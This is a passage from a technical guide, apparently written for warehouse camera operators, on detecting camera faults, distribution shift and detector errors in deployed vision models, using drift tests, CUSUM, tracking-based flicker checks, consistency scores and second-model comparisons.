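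Dropping the brightness condition and checking only for lost detail improves detection but causes many false alarms. This simpler rule caught every obstructed lens in the real photographs. It also flagged about a third of the normal photographs, even when its reference images came from the same camera.

The detector raised no false alarms in 9.09 hours of ordinary recordings, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.33 an hour (at 95 percent confidence), or about eight a day for each camera. The 345 recordings also averaged only about a minute and a half, so they probably contain few changes from day to night. In a separate test with simulated lighting changes, the detector raised false alarms on 22 percent of clips with rapid brightness changes, compared with 77 percent without the rule that suppresses alarms after such changes.

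Checks of brightness and detail often miss a moved camera because the new view has about the same amount of both as the old one. SAIM's published list of faults doesn't include moved cameras. Axis has a separate check for redirected views. Ma and colleagues tried matching visual landmarks between frames, which caught all six of their shifted clips but also flagged three of six unshifted ones.

Training on labelled faults works much better, as long as the camera stays the same. Ma and colleagues adapted an image-recognition network using frames from one camera. In that camera's footage from later days, the network caught 89 percent of tampered frames and raised false alarms on 5 percent of normal ones. On the second camera, it caught no tampering at any threshold that kept false alarms within 5 percent. Attarha, Shanmugi and Förster (*Poster*, 2026), who released the outdoor photographs, also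 found a trained network more accurate than fixed rules. They recommend rules where computing power is limited or a long calibration is impractical.

Operators most need evidence from continuous video of cameras that people have physically tampered with, but Ma and colleagues point out that no public dataset contains such video. The long videos in their test have artificial faults, and the real faults appear only in still photographs.

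### Why a good picture is a poor guide to accuracy

Many programs score images as a human viewer would, but these scores correlate only weakly with detector performance. *Machine vision-aware quality metrics for compressed image and video assessment* (2024) compared standard quality measures with the performance of a small object detector, YOLOv5s, on compressed material. The correlations were 0.21 and 0.24, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The tutorial *Embodied Multimedia* (2026) describes a similarly poor match in a database of more than 2.25 million annotated samples.

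One reason is that people judge the whole picture, while whether the detector finds a particular worker depends mostly on the pixels around that worker. A person 30 pixels tall and 10 wide fills about 0.1 percent of a 640 × 360 frame. Compression can smooth away that person's outline without making the picture look noticeably worse. Conversely, a grainy picture with a colour cast may look poor but cause no trouble for a detector trained on many such pictures. *Image Quality Assessment for Machines* (2025) cites the extreme case of adversarial examples, in which changes too small for people to notice cause a model to give a wrong answer with high confidence.

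Human-oriented quality scores aren't even very good at recognising degraded images. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on everyday photographs with added blur, noise and similar faults. Their AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.58 for the mildest faults, which is close to chance, and between 0.60 and 0.73 for the most severe. A monitor trained on the detector's internal signals reached at least 0.84 for the mildest faults and 0.96 for the most severe. Faults should be easier to recognise on a fixed camera with its own baseline, because the scene stays the same. Even so, a degraded image doesn't necessarily mean a detection error, as with the runway detector in fog.

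Image quality and detector accuracy can fall together as a single disturbance steadily increases. *The object detection method aids in image reconstruction evaluation* (2024) added increasing amounts of noise to knee MRI scans. The detector's recall and mAP fell along with standard quality measures, though its precision did not. Those measures compare each noisy image with the clean original, which a live camera doesn't have.

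SAIM measures how far a picture is from that camera's normal images, so it doesn't depend on human taste. But NVIDIA has published nothing that connects SAIM's score to a detector's errors. An operator can test this by taking recorded frames of people in the aisle, blurring them in steps with software, and counting how many of the original detections remain at each step. This needs no labels, but it leaves out anyone the detector missed in the original frames. If the detector in the example had already lost one in ten of the people it originally detected at a sharpness of 105, a limit of 96 would be too low.

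## Detecting a change in the incoming images

An image can be sharp and well lit but show a scene that looks unlike anything the monitor has on record. When the winter coats appear in the cold store, for example, brightness and sharpness barely change, so a monitor can detect the coats only by measuring the image's content.

### From frames to vectors

These measurements usually come from a *feature extractor*, a separate neural network that turns each frame into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Two common choices are CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images paired with captions, and DINOv2, which Meta trained on images alone. The operator downloads the network and leaves its weights unchanged. Images with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions, so the monitor can compare frames by comparing their vectors. The method needs nothing from the base model, so a stream-only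 monitor can use it.

The extractor works on a small copy of the frame. In *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, Rashidi (2026) shrank surveillance frames to 224 pixels and computed one vector for each. At that size, a worker who is 90 pixels tall in a 1920 × 1080 frame is about 19 pixels tall and has little effect on a vector that summarises the whole picture, much less than the floor and the lighting have.

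### Scoring a single frame

The monitor compares each new vector with a *reference set*, the stored vectors of frames that count as normal. Rashidi's nearest-neighbour score is

novelty = 1 − (cos(f, r₁) + … + cos(f, r₅)) / 5

where f is the new frame's vector and r₁ to r₅ are the five most similar vectors in the reference set. The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. If the five cosines average 0.96, the novelty is 0.04.

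The Mahalanobis distance replaces the stored vectors with their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together:

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 4, a gap of 4 from the mean adds 16 to d² for the first but only 1 for the second, so d² gives little weight to variation that is normal for the scene. For 512 features, Σ has 131,328 distinct entries, too many to estimate reliably from a few thousand near-identical frames. Engineers therefore stabilise the matrix, for example by adding a small constant to each diagonal entry. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026), which applies the method to audio, reports that this step was necessary.

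*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) tested four families of extractor with five scoring methods, using clear-weather street scenes as the reference set. One of the best combinations paired the image encoder of Grounding DINO with a normalizing flow, a network that learns how densely the reference vectors fill each region of the feature space. The researchers set the threshold so that 95 percent of ordinary images passed. At that setting, the monitor missed no images with heavy artificial fog, 36 percent of those with light fog, 35 percent of those with real rain and 16 percent of those with unexpected obstacles on the road. When an average of cosine similarities replaced the flow, the monitor missed 47 percent of the obstacle images.

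Rashidi's results on surveillance footage were much weaker. The task was to pick out frames with unusual events, such as a bicycle on a footpath. The AUROC averaged 0.70 when the reference frames came from the same dataset as the test frames. Catching 90 percent of the unusual frames produced a median of about 26,000 false alarms an hour, on a stream of 36,000 frames an hour. Rashidi counts every flagged frame as a separate alarm, so a guard would experience fewer but longer alarms.

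### Comparing a window of frames with the reference set

A monitor can also collect a window of frames and use a two-sample test to check whether they differ, as a group, from the reference set. This test can detect a small change that affects every frame, even if no single frame looks strange.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test works on one number per frame, such as the novelty score. Let F(s) be the share of frames that score s or less. The KS statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

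D = max over s of |F_ref(s) − F_win(s)|

If 75 percent of the reference frames and 30 percent of the frames in the window score 0.10 or less, and the gap is no wider at any other score, D is 0.45. With 1,000 reference frames and a window of 64, D would exceed about 0.175 only 5 percent of the time if the frames were independent and came from the same source.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares whole vectors. It uses a similarity function k, often k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

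MMD² = average k within the reference + average k within the window − 2 × average k between the two

If the average similarity is 0.60 within one group, 0.62 within the other and 0.58 between them, MMD² is 0.06. If the between-group average drops to 0.30, MMD² rises to 0.62. To judge whether a value is large, the monitor repeatedly shuffles the frames between the two groups and counts how often the result is at least as high. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) combines both tests to monitor a text classifier, applying KS to the classifier's scores and MMD to its internal vectors.

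A significant result is evidence of a difference, but the difference may be tiny. With 10,000 frames in each group, a D of 0.02 is enough to reject the null hypothesis.

### Alibi-Detect and NannyML on aerial images

Operators can use open-source libraries such as Alibi-Detect and NannyML instead of writing these tests themselves. Almansour and Tonguz (2026) compared the two libraries on aerial photographs in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*. They trained three image classifiers on one collection, RESISC45, and then ran them on images of the same classes from two others, AID and UC Merced. Accuracy fell in every case, by varying amounts.

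| Classifier | RESISC45 to AID | RESISC45 to UC Merced |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.5% to 88.2% | 98.2% to 84.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 97.7% to 91.0% | 98.4% to 88.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 97.9% to 93.3% | 98.8% to 91.5% |

The researchers ran four tests from each library on windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. Detection generally improved with window size. Alibi-Detect's Cramér–von Mises test adds up the squared gaps between the two curves instead of taking the largest. For ResNet-18 on UC Merced images, it detected the shift in most windows even at 16 images. NannyML's Hellinger test, which compares histograms, detected the shift in few windows of that size but improved as the windows grew. Sixteen images probably leave most bars of a histogram empty. The rankings changed with the classifier and the image collection, so we can't tell from these results which test would suit a warehouse.

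The detection rate covers only shifted windows, so a test that flagged everything would score 100 percent. An operator also needs to know how often the test flags ordinary windows. The features in this comparison came from the layer just before each classifier's output, so repeating the comparison with a purchased model would require access to the model's internals or a separate feature extractor.

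Run time depended on the software as well as the statistical test. Alibi-Detect's KS test ran faster than NannyML's version of the same test, and Alibi-Detect's MMD, which can use a GPU, was faster than the tests that ran on the CPU. These timings exclude feature extraction and the wait for a window to fill. Almansour and Tonguz also tried six methods from a third library, PyTorch-OOD, that score each image as it arrives, taking 0.1 to 3.7 milliseconds. On UC Merced images with ResNet-18, the best of these methods, a Mahalanobis score, reached an AUROC of only 0.77.

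### Treating video as a sequence

Fixed windows are awkward for live video because a short window misses small changes and a long one delays the alarm. The *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) detector does not need a window length because it adds up evidence frame by frame.

Suppose the monitor computes one novelty score per second and expresses it in standard deviations from its normal mean, as in the fog example. Call this value z. Assume that z follows a bell curve centred on 0 before the change and on 1 after it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of a given z is

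−(z − 1)²/2 + z²/2 = z − ½

A value above ½ is therefore evidence for a change, and a value below ½ is evidence against one. If the scores are independent, the evidence adds up. The monitor doesn't know when the change began, so it keeps the largest sum over all possible starting points. That amounts to a running total that never falls below zero:

S_now = max(0, S_before + z − ½)

The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. If S starts at zero and z takes the values 0.2, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.6, S becomes 0, 0.9, 1.3 and then 2.4.

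The size of the change, here 1, is an assumption. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) has the user specify the smallest shift worth detecting, and sets the threshold from the acceptable average time to a false alarm. According to *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), CUSUM minimises the worst-case detection delay for a given limit on the false-alarm rate.

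A standard approximation gives these averages for the example:

| Threshold h | Delay after a real change | Time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 seconds | 16 minutes |
| 10 | 20 seconds | 39 hours |
| 15 | 30 seconds | 8 months |

If the scores were independent, each extra ten seconds of delay would make false alarms roughly 150 times rarer.

### Why neighbouring frames break the tests

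Consecutive video frames are nearly identical. At 25 frames per second, a window of 64 frames covers 2.6 seconds, perhaps a single worker walking past. Suppose every frame in that window gets the same novelty score, one that a fifth of normal frames exceed. All 64 scores then fall at the same point on the reference curve, and D is about 0.8, far above the limit of 0.175. The test falsely detects a change because it counts one ordinary moment as 64 independent observations. Shuffling frames for MMD has the same flaw because it breaks up the runs of similar frames in real video.

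CUSUM fails in a similar way. If low sun through the dock door holds z at 1 for a minute, S climbs by ½ every second and passes 15 after half a minute. The table gives eight months without a false alarm because 30 such scores in a row would be practically impossible if scores were independent, but the sun may cause such a run every clear afternoon. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) makes the same objection, arguing that CUSUM assumes the noise is stable or known and that in city driving it is neither.

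Some newer sequential tests have a mathematical guarantee. *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains one whose running score grows as evidence accumulates. If the monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 100, the chance of it ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 percent. But the guarantee requires *exchangeable* data, meaning that any order of the observations is equally likely.

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, measured what happens without that condition. They attached such a test to forecasting models on five real data streams, including weather and road traffic. At their 5 percent setting, the guarantee would allow false alarms in about 7 of 135 runs, but all 135 raised at least one alarm. Although some of those alarms may have reflected real changes in the streams, the system also raised alarms in all 60 runs on synthetic data with no such changes.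 Its own scores therefore broke the condition, though the researchers did not isolate which part of the system was responsible. When they fed the test independent scores, at most 1 run in 60 raised an alarm.

Han and Qu recommend reporting how often a detector fires on clean data. For the aisle, that means running the monitor over a few recorded weeks of normal operation, counting the alarms and raising the threshold until the number of alarms is tolerable. Using one frame a minute instead of 25 a second also helps, though it can't remove dependence between frames that lasts all afternoon.

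In a street-camera test in *BLAST* (2025), the change to detect is a car driving into view. An equally sensitive monitor in an aisle would raise an alarm for every passing forklift.

### STREAM-OOD at New York intersections

Khalili, Bardey and Smyth, in *STREAM-OOD* (2026), built a detector for continuous traffic-camera video. They used 1,440 hours of video from 30 New York City intersections, with 679 labelled changes lasting from about three minutes to more than twelve hours. The changes included rain, snow, scaffolding and rare vehicles, as well as covered lenses and tilted views that they added artificially.

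The system uses an unchanged feature extractor to turn frames into vectors, then compares them with a stored representation of normal traffic to compute a standardised novelty score. It updates that representation, but a gate restricts updates while the score suggests a lasting change, so that the system doesn't come to treat a week of scaffolding as normal. The last stage estimates at each step how likely it is that conditions have just changed. Older methods of this kind fix that probability, called the *hazard*, in advance. Khalili and colleagues trained a small network to set it from the current score, the score's latest change and recent average, and the state of the gate.

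| Method | Delay (frames) | False alarms per hour | Alerts per real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Fixed hazard | 3.8 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Fixed hazard, tuned | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Learned hazard | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The learned version improves on CUSUM in every column and generalizes to new locations. After training on 20 intersections, it had a delay of 3.2 frames and 1.7 false alarms an hour at 10 others. Training required labelled examples of changes, which a warehouse would have to collect or borrow.

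Even 1.6 false alarms an hour is about 38 a day for one camera, or some 300 for a site with eight. Khalili and colleagues also show that, for very low false-alarm probabilities ε, any detector's average delay is at least log(1/ε) divided by a measure of how different the scores are before and after the change. For the one-standard-deviation shift in the CUSUM example, that measure is ½, so the minimum delay is about 9 scores at a 1 percent false-alarm probability and 18 at 0.01 percent. Getting both fewer false alarms and faster detection requires a feature that separates the two conditions more clearly.

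The labels in this dataset mark changes in the scene, so the results measure how well the system detects rain or scaffolding. They don't include how many vehicles a traffic counter missed in the rain.

### Harmless changes and familiar failures

Suppose the warehouse repaints its grey floor green over a weekend. On Monday every vector has moved, every frame scores as novel, D is close to 1 and the CUSUM total keeps climbing. If the vendor trained the detector on floors of many colours, it may still find people as well as before, in which case the monitor has correctly detected a harmless change.

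Measured cases are rarely that clear-cut, but many come close. In the mildest shift Almansour and Tonguz tested, moving from RESISC45 to AID lowered the ViT-B/16 classifier's accuracy by 4.6 points. If a monitor flagged every AID image, 14 of every 15 warnings would be for images the classifier got right. Similarly, the runway monitor rejected nearly every foggy image, although the detector handled most of them.

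In a harder case, Keser and colleagues used German street scenes as the reference set, and their best monitors flagged practically every image from Indian roads. Yet a segmentation network trained on the German scenes, which assigns a class to every pixel, still averaged 63 percent accuracy across classes on the same Indian images. Since every image was novel, a yes-or-no warning couldn't help, so they ranked the images by novelty and kept only the most familiar quarter. Accuracy rose to 65 percent, and the average overlap between predicted and true regions (IoU) rose from 44 to 49 percent. Novelty was thus related to error, but discarding three quarters of the images improved the results only slightly.

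How much a shift lowers accuracy also depends on the model. On the UC Merced images, accuracy fell by 13.8 points for ResNet-18 but only 7.4 for ViT-B/16. A monitor that checks only the incoming images would give the same warning for both models. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, argue that a single robustness score hides what makes a driving system fail, and they test scene, season, weather, time of day and traffic separately.

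Conversely, a model can fail on a familiar scene. The three aerial classifiers got 1.2 to 2.5 percent of test images wrong even when those images came from the same collection as their training images. The runway detector made the same kind of error on ordinary test images. No test for change can find these errors because the incoming images have not changed.

Errors can also increase when the distribution of images stays the same but the relationship between images and correct labels changes. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, the documentation of a data-testing library, calls this *concept drift* and gives the example of a new vehicle variant that looks like an existing class but belongs in another. In the aisle, a safety officer might decide that ride-on pallet trucks now count as forklifts. The trucks have driven past the camera for years, so their vectors are familiar, but from that day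 the detector labels every one of them wrongly. *WATCH* (2025) illustrates a similar case in which a test on the inputs alone raises no alarm, but a test that also uses correct labels does.

Once the floor is dry on Monday, somebody should walk the aisle in front of the camera and check the detections before relearning the baseline. Relearning first would stop the alarm without showing whether the detector still works.

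### Choosing a reference set for a bought model

Keser and colleagues built their reference set from the segmentation network's training images, so a high score meant that an image was unlike any of them. The buyer of a commercial detector usually can't build a reference set this way.

A public dataset is a poor substitute for reference frames from the monitored scene. When Rashidi took the reference frames from one surveillance dataset and the test frames from another, the average AUROC for unusual events dropped from 0.70 to 0.50, which is chance. Switching to a Mahalanobis score made almost no difference. Of the four extractors, DINOv2 had the highest average within a dataset (0.73) and the lowest across datasets (0.49). Rashidi attributes the drop to vectors that mostly describe the background, which makes ordinary frames from a new scene look strange too. For example, STREAM-OOD lists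 forklifts as rare vehicles, and a monitor using reference frames from New York streets would flag the warehouse's normal traffic as an anomaly.

The remaining option is to use frames from the operator's own cameras as the reference. The text-classifier monitor in *Online Shift Detection* similarly takes the first 100 or 200 scores of its stream as its reference. A monitor built this way detects changes since installation. It can't show that the detector was unsuited to the site from the first day, because the site's own images define what is normal.

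An operator can partly fix this by labelling a sample of the frames, checking the detector on them and building the reference set from periods when it performed well. A low novelty score then means the scene resembles conditions in which the detector has worked, which is more useful to know than that it resembles last month. The sample has to include night shifts, busy hours and open dock doors. One frame a minute for four weeks gives about 40,000 frames, far more varied than the same number from half an hour of video. Vendors could also help without releasing images by running a public extractor over their training set and supplying the mean and covariance of the vectors.

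The operator must also decide whether to let the reference set change. *Online Shift Detection* keeps it fixed because its sequential tests are only valid against a fixed reference. *LargeMonitor* (2026), a system for models that keep learning, compares each new batch of images with a sliding memory of recent ones. A sliding memory adapts to the seasons, but it also hides any other change that is slow enough, such as dust building up on a lens. Keeping both references adds little computation, because the extractor computes each frame's vector only once. If the score against last week's frames stays low while the score against the original set climbs, the scene has drifted gradually, and the operator should label some new frames.

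## Comparing predictions across frames, altered images and models

A monitor with output access can compare the detector's predictions with one another, whereas image-quality checks and novelty scores don't use those predictions. If the detector reports a person at some spot and then, 40 milliseconds later, reports nobody there, one of the two predictions is probably wrong, and the monitor can raise a warning without knowing which. The prediction used for comparison can come from the next frame, an altered copy of the same frame, another viewpoint or a different model.

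### A person who vanishes for one frame

Suppose the detector reports a worker in frames 1 to 9, nobody in frame 10 and the worker again in frame 11. People don't disappear for a twenty-fifth of a second, so the detector probably missed the worker in frame 10. *Albireo* (2026), a paper on running video detectors on small computers, calls a brief miss like this *detector flicker*. The detector scores each frame separately, so motion blur, a lighting change or a partial obstruction can push a confidence score from just above the threshold to just below it while the worker stays in view.

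To find the gap, the monitor has to link detections across frames, which engineers call tracking. A simple tracking rule has four steps:

1. A new detection joins an existing track if its box overlaps the track's predicted box with an IoU of at least 0.5. Otherwise it starts a new track.
2. After three matches in a row, the track counts as confirmed.
3. If a confirmed track has no match in a frame, the monitor keeps the track for up to two frames and moves its box along at the last known speed.
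4. If a detection matches the moved box within that time, the monitor reports a probable missed object in the frames between. If none does, the track ends.

The predicted box usually comes from a Kalman filter, which estimates position and speed from a series of noisy measurements. *Albireo* also fills in at most two missed detections in a row by default. It repairs the output by publishing the predicted box in place of the missing detection, whereas a monitor would report the gap. *Albireo* does not feed the predicted box back into the filter as a measurement.

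Frame rate strongly affects how much the boxes before and after a gap overlap. The worker who is 30 pixels tall and 10 wide in the resized frame walks across the picture at 1.4 metres per second. At 25 frames per second, the box moves about 1 pixel per frame, so the boxes before and after a one-frame gap still overlap with an IoU of about 0.67. At 5 frames per second, the box moves about 5 pixels per frame, and the two boxes barely touch. At that rate, without the motion prediction in step 3, the monitor would record one worker leaving and another arriving.

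This rule can report the miss in frame 10 only after frame 11 arrives. This delay is acceptable for counting flickers per hour, but a forklift that needed to stop in frame 10 gets the warning late. The monitor could warn as soon as the track loses its match, but then every worker who steps behind a rack would set it off. An installer can reduce these false alarms by marking the places where people normally go out of view, such as doorways and the edges of the picture.

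The rule can also flag a correct output and accept the incorrect ones around it. If the detector labels a coat on a hook "person" in frames 1 to 9 and in frame 11, but not in frame 10, the monitor reports a missed person in frame 10, the only frame that the detector got right.

Some perception software already fills short gaps in detection, as *Albireo* does. The software's messages then show a smooth track with no flicker, so the operator should ask the vendor for the raw detections.

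### Why a person who is never detected triggers nothing

Every track begins with a detection. The worker half hidden by a pallet may score about 0.42, below the threshold of 0.5, in every frame while standing there, because whatever hides the worker in one frame usually does so in the next. No track begins, so there is no broken track for the monitor to flag.

A low flicker rate is poor evidence of high recall, because a detector can miss the same person in every frame without flickering. In a scene with ten workers, for example, one detector might miss each worker in a tenth of the frames, at scattered times, while another finds the same nine workers in every frame and never finds the tenth. Both have 90 percent recall, but a flicker monitor would warn constantly about the first and never about the second. The tenth worker is in far more danger with the second detector.

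Access to detections below the threshold would help. Thirty consecutive detections at 0.42, all in a plausible place and moving as a person moves, are better evidence of a person than one. A monitor that tracks these weak detections could warn about the half-hidden worker, but it would also warn about the coats, which hang still and produce low scores all day, unless someone had marked the hooks.

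### Nine altered copies of one image

The same kind of comparison works on a single image. Brightening a photograph slightly doesn't move the people in it, so a good detector should still put its boxes in the same places. *Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measures this consistency with a score, the CCS, that needs no ground truth and no change to the detector.

Comparing predictions on altered images requires a way to send images to the detector, which is more than the output access described so far. An operator who only receives detection messages from a sealed box would need a second licensed copy of the software or a way to feed the box an altered stream.

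For each image, the method works as follows:

1. Make nine copies, each with a mild change in brightness, contrast, blur, noise, sharpness or colour. None of the copies is cropped, stretched or rotated, so every object keeps its position.
2. Run the detector on each copy.
3. For each pair of copies, compute the IoU between every box in one and every box in the other, and set any value of 0.5 or less to zero.
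4. Match the boxes one to one so that the total IoU is as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, does this.
5. Average the IoU of the matched boxes. This is the pair's score, γ. If there are no matches, γ is 0.
6. Average γ over all pairs.

With M copies, and γᵢⱼ as the score for copies i and j, the formula is

CCS = (sum of γᵢⱼ over all i ≠ j) / (M(M − 1))

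Manoharan and colleagues give an example with three copies. The detector finds two objects in copies 1 and 2, and the matched boxes overlap by 0.5625 and 0.60, so γ for that pair is 0.58. In copy 3 it finds only one object. Its box overlaps the matching box in copy 2 by 0.59 and the one in copy 1 by 0.47. Step 3 sets the 0.47 to zero, so the CCS is (0.58 + 0.59 + 0) / 3, or about 0.39.

Copy 2 in this example has a box with no match in copy 3, but this doesn't lower the pair's score, because γ averages only the matched boxes. The CCS can therefore hide uncertainty about one person when someone else is clearly in view. Suppose two workers are in the aisle, and the detector finds the first in all nine copies but the second in only four. If the boxes line up equally well, the image gets the same CCS as it would if the detector had found both workers in every copy.

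An image without any detections scores 0. This is suitable if the detector has missed a worker, but an empty aisle also scores 0. An operator would probably have to exclude frames without detections to avoid too many warnings at night, but this would also exclude frames in which the detector missed every worker.

There is a mathematical reason for the zero. Manoharan and colleagues consider an image with a single object, which the detector finds in each copy with probability p, independently and with a perfect box. If two empty copies count as agreeing, the probability that two copies agree is

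p² + (1 − p)²

The expected agreement between two copies, p² + (1 − p)², rises from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 1 at p = 1, so among detectors that are right more than half the time, better ones have higher agreement. But the formula is symmetrical around p = 0.5, so a detector that finds the object in 10 percent of copies has an agreement of 0.82, the same as one that finds it in 90 percent. Scoring a pair as 0 when the detector finds nothing in either copy removes the second term. The expected score is then p², which is 0.81 for the better detector and 0.01 for the worse one.

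### How often the consensus score picks the better detector

Manoharan and colleagues designed the score mainly to compare two detectors, such as an old version and a new one. They trained detectors to find cars and trucks in Open Images, a public photograph collection, and tested them on 1,000 street scenes from KITTI, a driving dataset. For each test image, they checked whether the detector with the higher CCS also performed better when judged against the labels.

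They used three measures that require labels. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). OC-cost adds up the corrections needed to turn the detections into the labelled boxes. The third, pPDQ, combines how accurately each box is placed with the probability given to the correct class.

| Detectors compared | Agreement with F1 | With OC-cost | With pPDQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet | 95% | 89% | 76% |
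| Faster R-CNN and SSD | 91% | 89% | 81% |
| RetinaNet, shorter and longer training | 89% | 91% | 71% |
| Faster R-CNN, barely and fully trained | 73% | 77% | 62% |

The abstract reports over 90 percent agreement with all three measures, but only 3 of these 12 results reach 90 percent. The lowest row compares an early version of a detector with a much better trained one. An operator faces roughly the same comparison when a vendor offers an update.

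The percentages also leave out most of the images. For the first pair, the 95 percent agreement with F1 is based on 130 of the 1,000 images. This subset excludes images where the two detectors had nearly equal F1 scores or close CCS values. An operator without labels can apply only the CCS filter. Judging by the published percentages, the CCS values differed clearly on about 290 images, and the F1 scores were nearly tied on about 160 of these. In live use, then, more than half of the clear differences in CCS would be on images where neither detector was much better.

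CCS still did far better than simpler signals. Manoharan and colleagues tried three of these on the first pair of detectors. The average confidence score agreed with F1 on 55 percent of the images the researchers kept, the variation in the number of detections across copies on 46 percent, and the average overlap without one-to-one matching on 56 percent. All three are close to the 50 percent expected by chance. The low figure for detection counts is a little surprising, since an unstable count seems like a direct sign of missed objects.

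An operator who has one detector, rather than a choice of two, needs to know whether a low score identifies the frames that this detector gets wrong, and the comparison of pairs doesn't measure that. The method is also slow. Nine runs of the detector took about 265 milliseconds per image on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre processor, while the matching and averaging took about 4. A warehouse computer would probably have to check only one frame every few seconds.

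### Depth predictions from a moving camera

A camera mounted on the forklift, unlike the one above the aisle, records the same rack from many positions. This allows a geometric check on a depth network, a model that uses a single image to estimate the distance to the surface at each pixel. If the network estimates that a rack is 5 metres ahead and the forklift then drives 1 metre towards it, the next estimate should be 4 metres.

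*UfM\** (Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze, 2026), short for "Uncertainty from Motion", makes this comparison efficiently. For each frame, the program groups neighbouring pixels into three-dimensional blobs (Gaussian distributions), each with a centre and a spread. It uses the camera's known position and orientation to project the blobs from earlier frames into the current picture, and pairs old and new blobs that overlap there. Then it measures the distance in space between the two blobs in each pair. The running average of the squared distances is the disagreement for that region, and the program converts it into an uncertainty for every pixel.

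Pairing the blobs in the picture, rather than in space, lets the score include large changes in estimated distance. If the network first puts a rack at 4 metres and then at 6, the two blobs still overlap in the picture, so the two-metre jump enters the score. A program that looked for the nearest blob in space might treat them as separate objects because they are so far apart.

The method runs the network once per frame and needs fewer than 700 blobs for a whole room. Sudhakar and colleagues ran it at 30 frames per second on a miniature car's small processor.

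They tested whether the uncertainty was *calibrated*, meaning that stated confidence matches how often the network is right. For example, when the program is 80 percent confident that the true distance lies within 25 percent of the prediction, that should hold for 80 percent of those pixels. They ran an unmodified, ready-made network, Depth Anything V2, on 100 indoor recordings from the ScanNet dataset. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.23 for an earlier version that stored individual points instead of blobs.

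The average hides poor calibration for both versions on some of the indoor recordings. The outdoor results were worse. Sudhakar and colleagues took networks trained on indoor scenes and ran them on forests, city streets and driving videos, where almost none of the predicted depths were close to correct. The uncertainty should have risen greatly, but it stayed comparatively low.

The disagreement can't be much larger than the spread of the network's predictions. Suppose the network was trained only on images of rooms and predicts that everything is between 2 and 3 metres away. If the nearest building is really 80 metres away, every prediction of its distance is wrong by at least 77 metres, but no two predictions differ by more than 1 metre. The error is consistent, like missing the same worker in every frame.

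UfM* also assumes that the scene is static and that the camera's position is known, though it tolerated modest position errors. Walking people violate the first assumption, so on a forklift the method could check the distance to racks and walls but is poorly suited to checking the distance to people. A fixed camera gains nothing from the method because it has only one viewpoint.

### Adding a second model

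Comparing a model's own predictions across frames or altered images can't reveal an error that it makes every time. A second model might reveal the error, for example by detecting a worker the base model always misses.

A monitor can compare two object detectors by running both on the same frame and matching their boxes by IoU. An unmatched box from the second detector may be an object the base model missed, while one from the base model may be a false detection. This requires only the base model's outputs, the video and enough computing power to run the second detector.

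The two detectors must use matching thresholds and labeling rules. If one has a threshold of 0.5 and the other 0.3, many of the leftover boxes will come from that difference. The same happens if one model labels a person riding a forklift as a person and the other includes the rider in the forklift's box.

The second model can be a *vision-language model*, such as CLIP, instead of a detector. Such a model can compare a picture with a written description. An operator could crop the area around a pallet, use the model to turn the crop into a vector, and check whether it is closer to the vector for "a person crouching beside a pallet" or the one for "a pallet with nobody near it". This doesn't strictly require training on the site's own images, though hospitals that tried something similar did train on their own images.

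### A monitor for a commercial brain-haemorrhage detector

Some of the best evidence on monitoring a vendor's model comes from medical imaging, where hospitals buy detectors whose internals they can't inspect. In March 2026, Gonzalez, Fang and colleagues presented a monitor for such detectors at the European Society of Radiology's *Research Presentation Session*. The main product they monitored detects bleeding inside the skull on CT scans and has clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

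The researchers trained a vision-language model on 4,648 head scans from their own hospital, using the accompanying radiologists' reports instead of hand-drawn labels. Carey reports in *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures* that they then turned each scan into a vector and computed its average cosine distance from a reference set containing only scans without bleeding that the vendor's model had correctly classified as negative.

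This is similar to the novelty score for camera frames, but the reference set consists of scans that the vendor's model was right to pass. A large distance means that a new scan looks unlike those, so if the model passed it, the model may have missed something.

On the hospital's test scans, the vendor's model had a sensitivity (recall) of 0.64, missing 206 of the 567 scans with bleeding. It correctly labeled 83 percent of the scans without bleeding. Gonzalez and colleagues raised the sensitivity to 0.75 and then to 0.81 by using the monitor's score with thresholds chosen on separate validation data. At a sensitivity of 0.81, the combined system would find about 100 of the 206 missed cases and still miss a little over 100.

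The abstract describes the accompanying rise in false positives as moderate but gives no number, so it's hard to judge the trade-off. The results also come only from the hospital whose scans trained the monitor.

To copy this in the aisle, an operator would collect frames that the detector had correctly reported as empty and flag any new "empty" frame that looked different from them. A worker 19 pixels tall barely changes the vector for a whole frame, so the monitor would have to compute vectors for small sections of the frame. Somebody would also have to confirm that the reference frames were empty, because warehouses have no equivalent of the written expert opinion that hospitals have for every scan.

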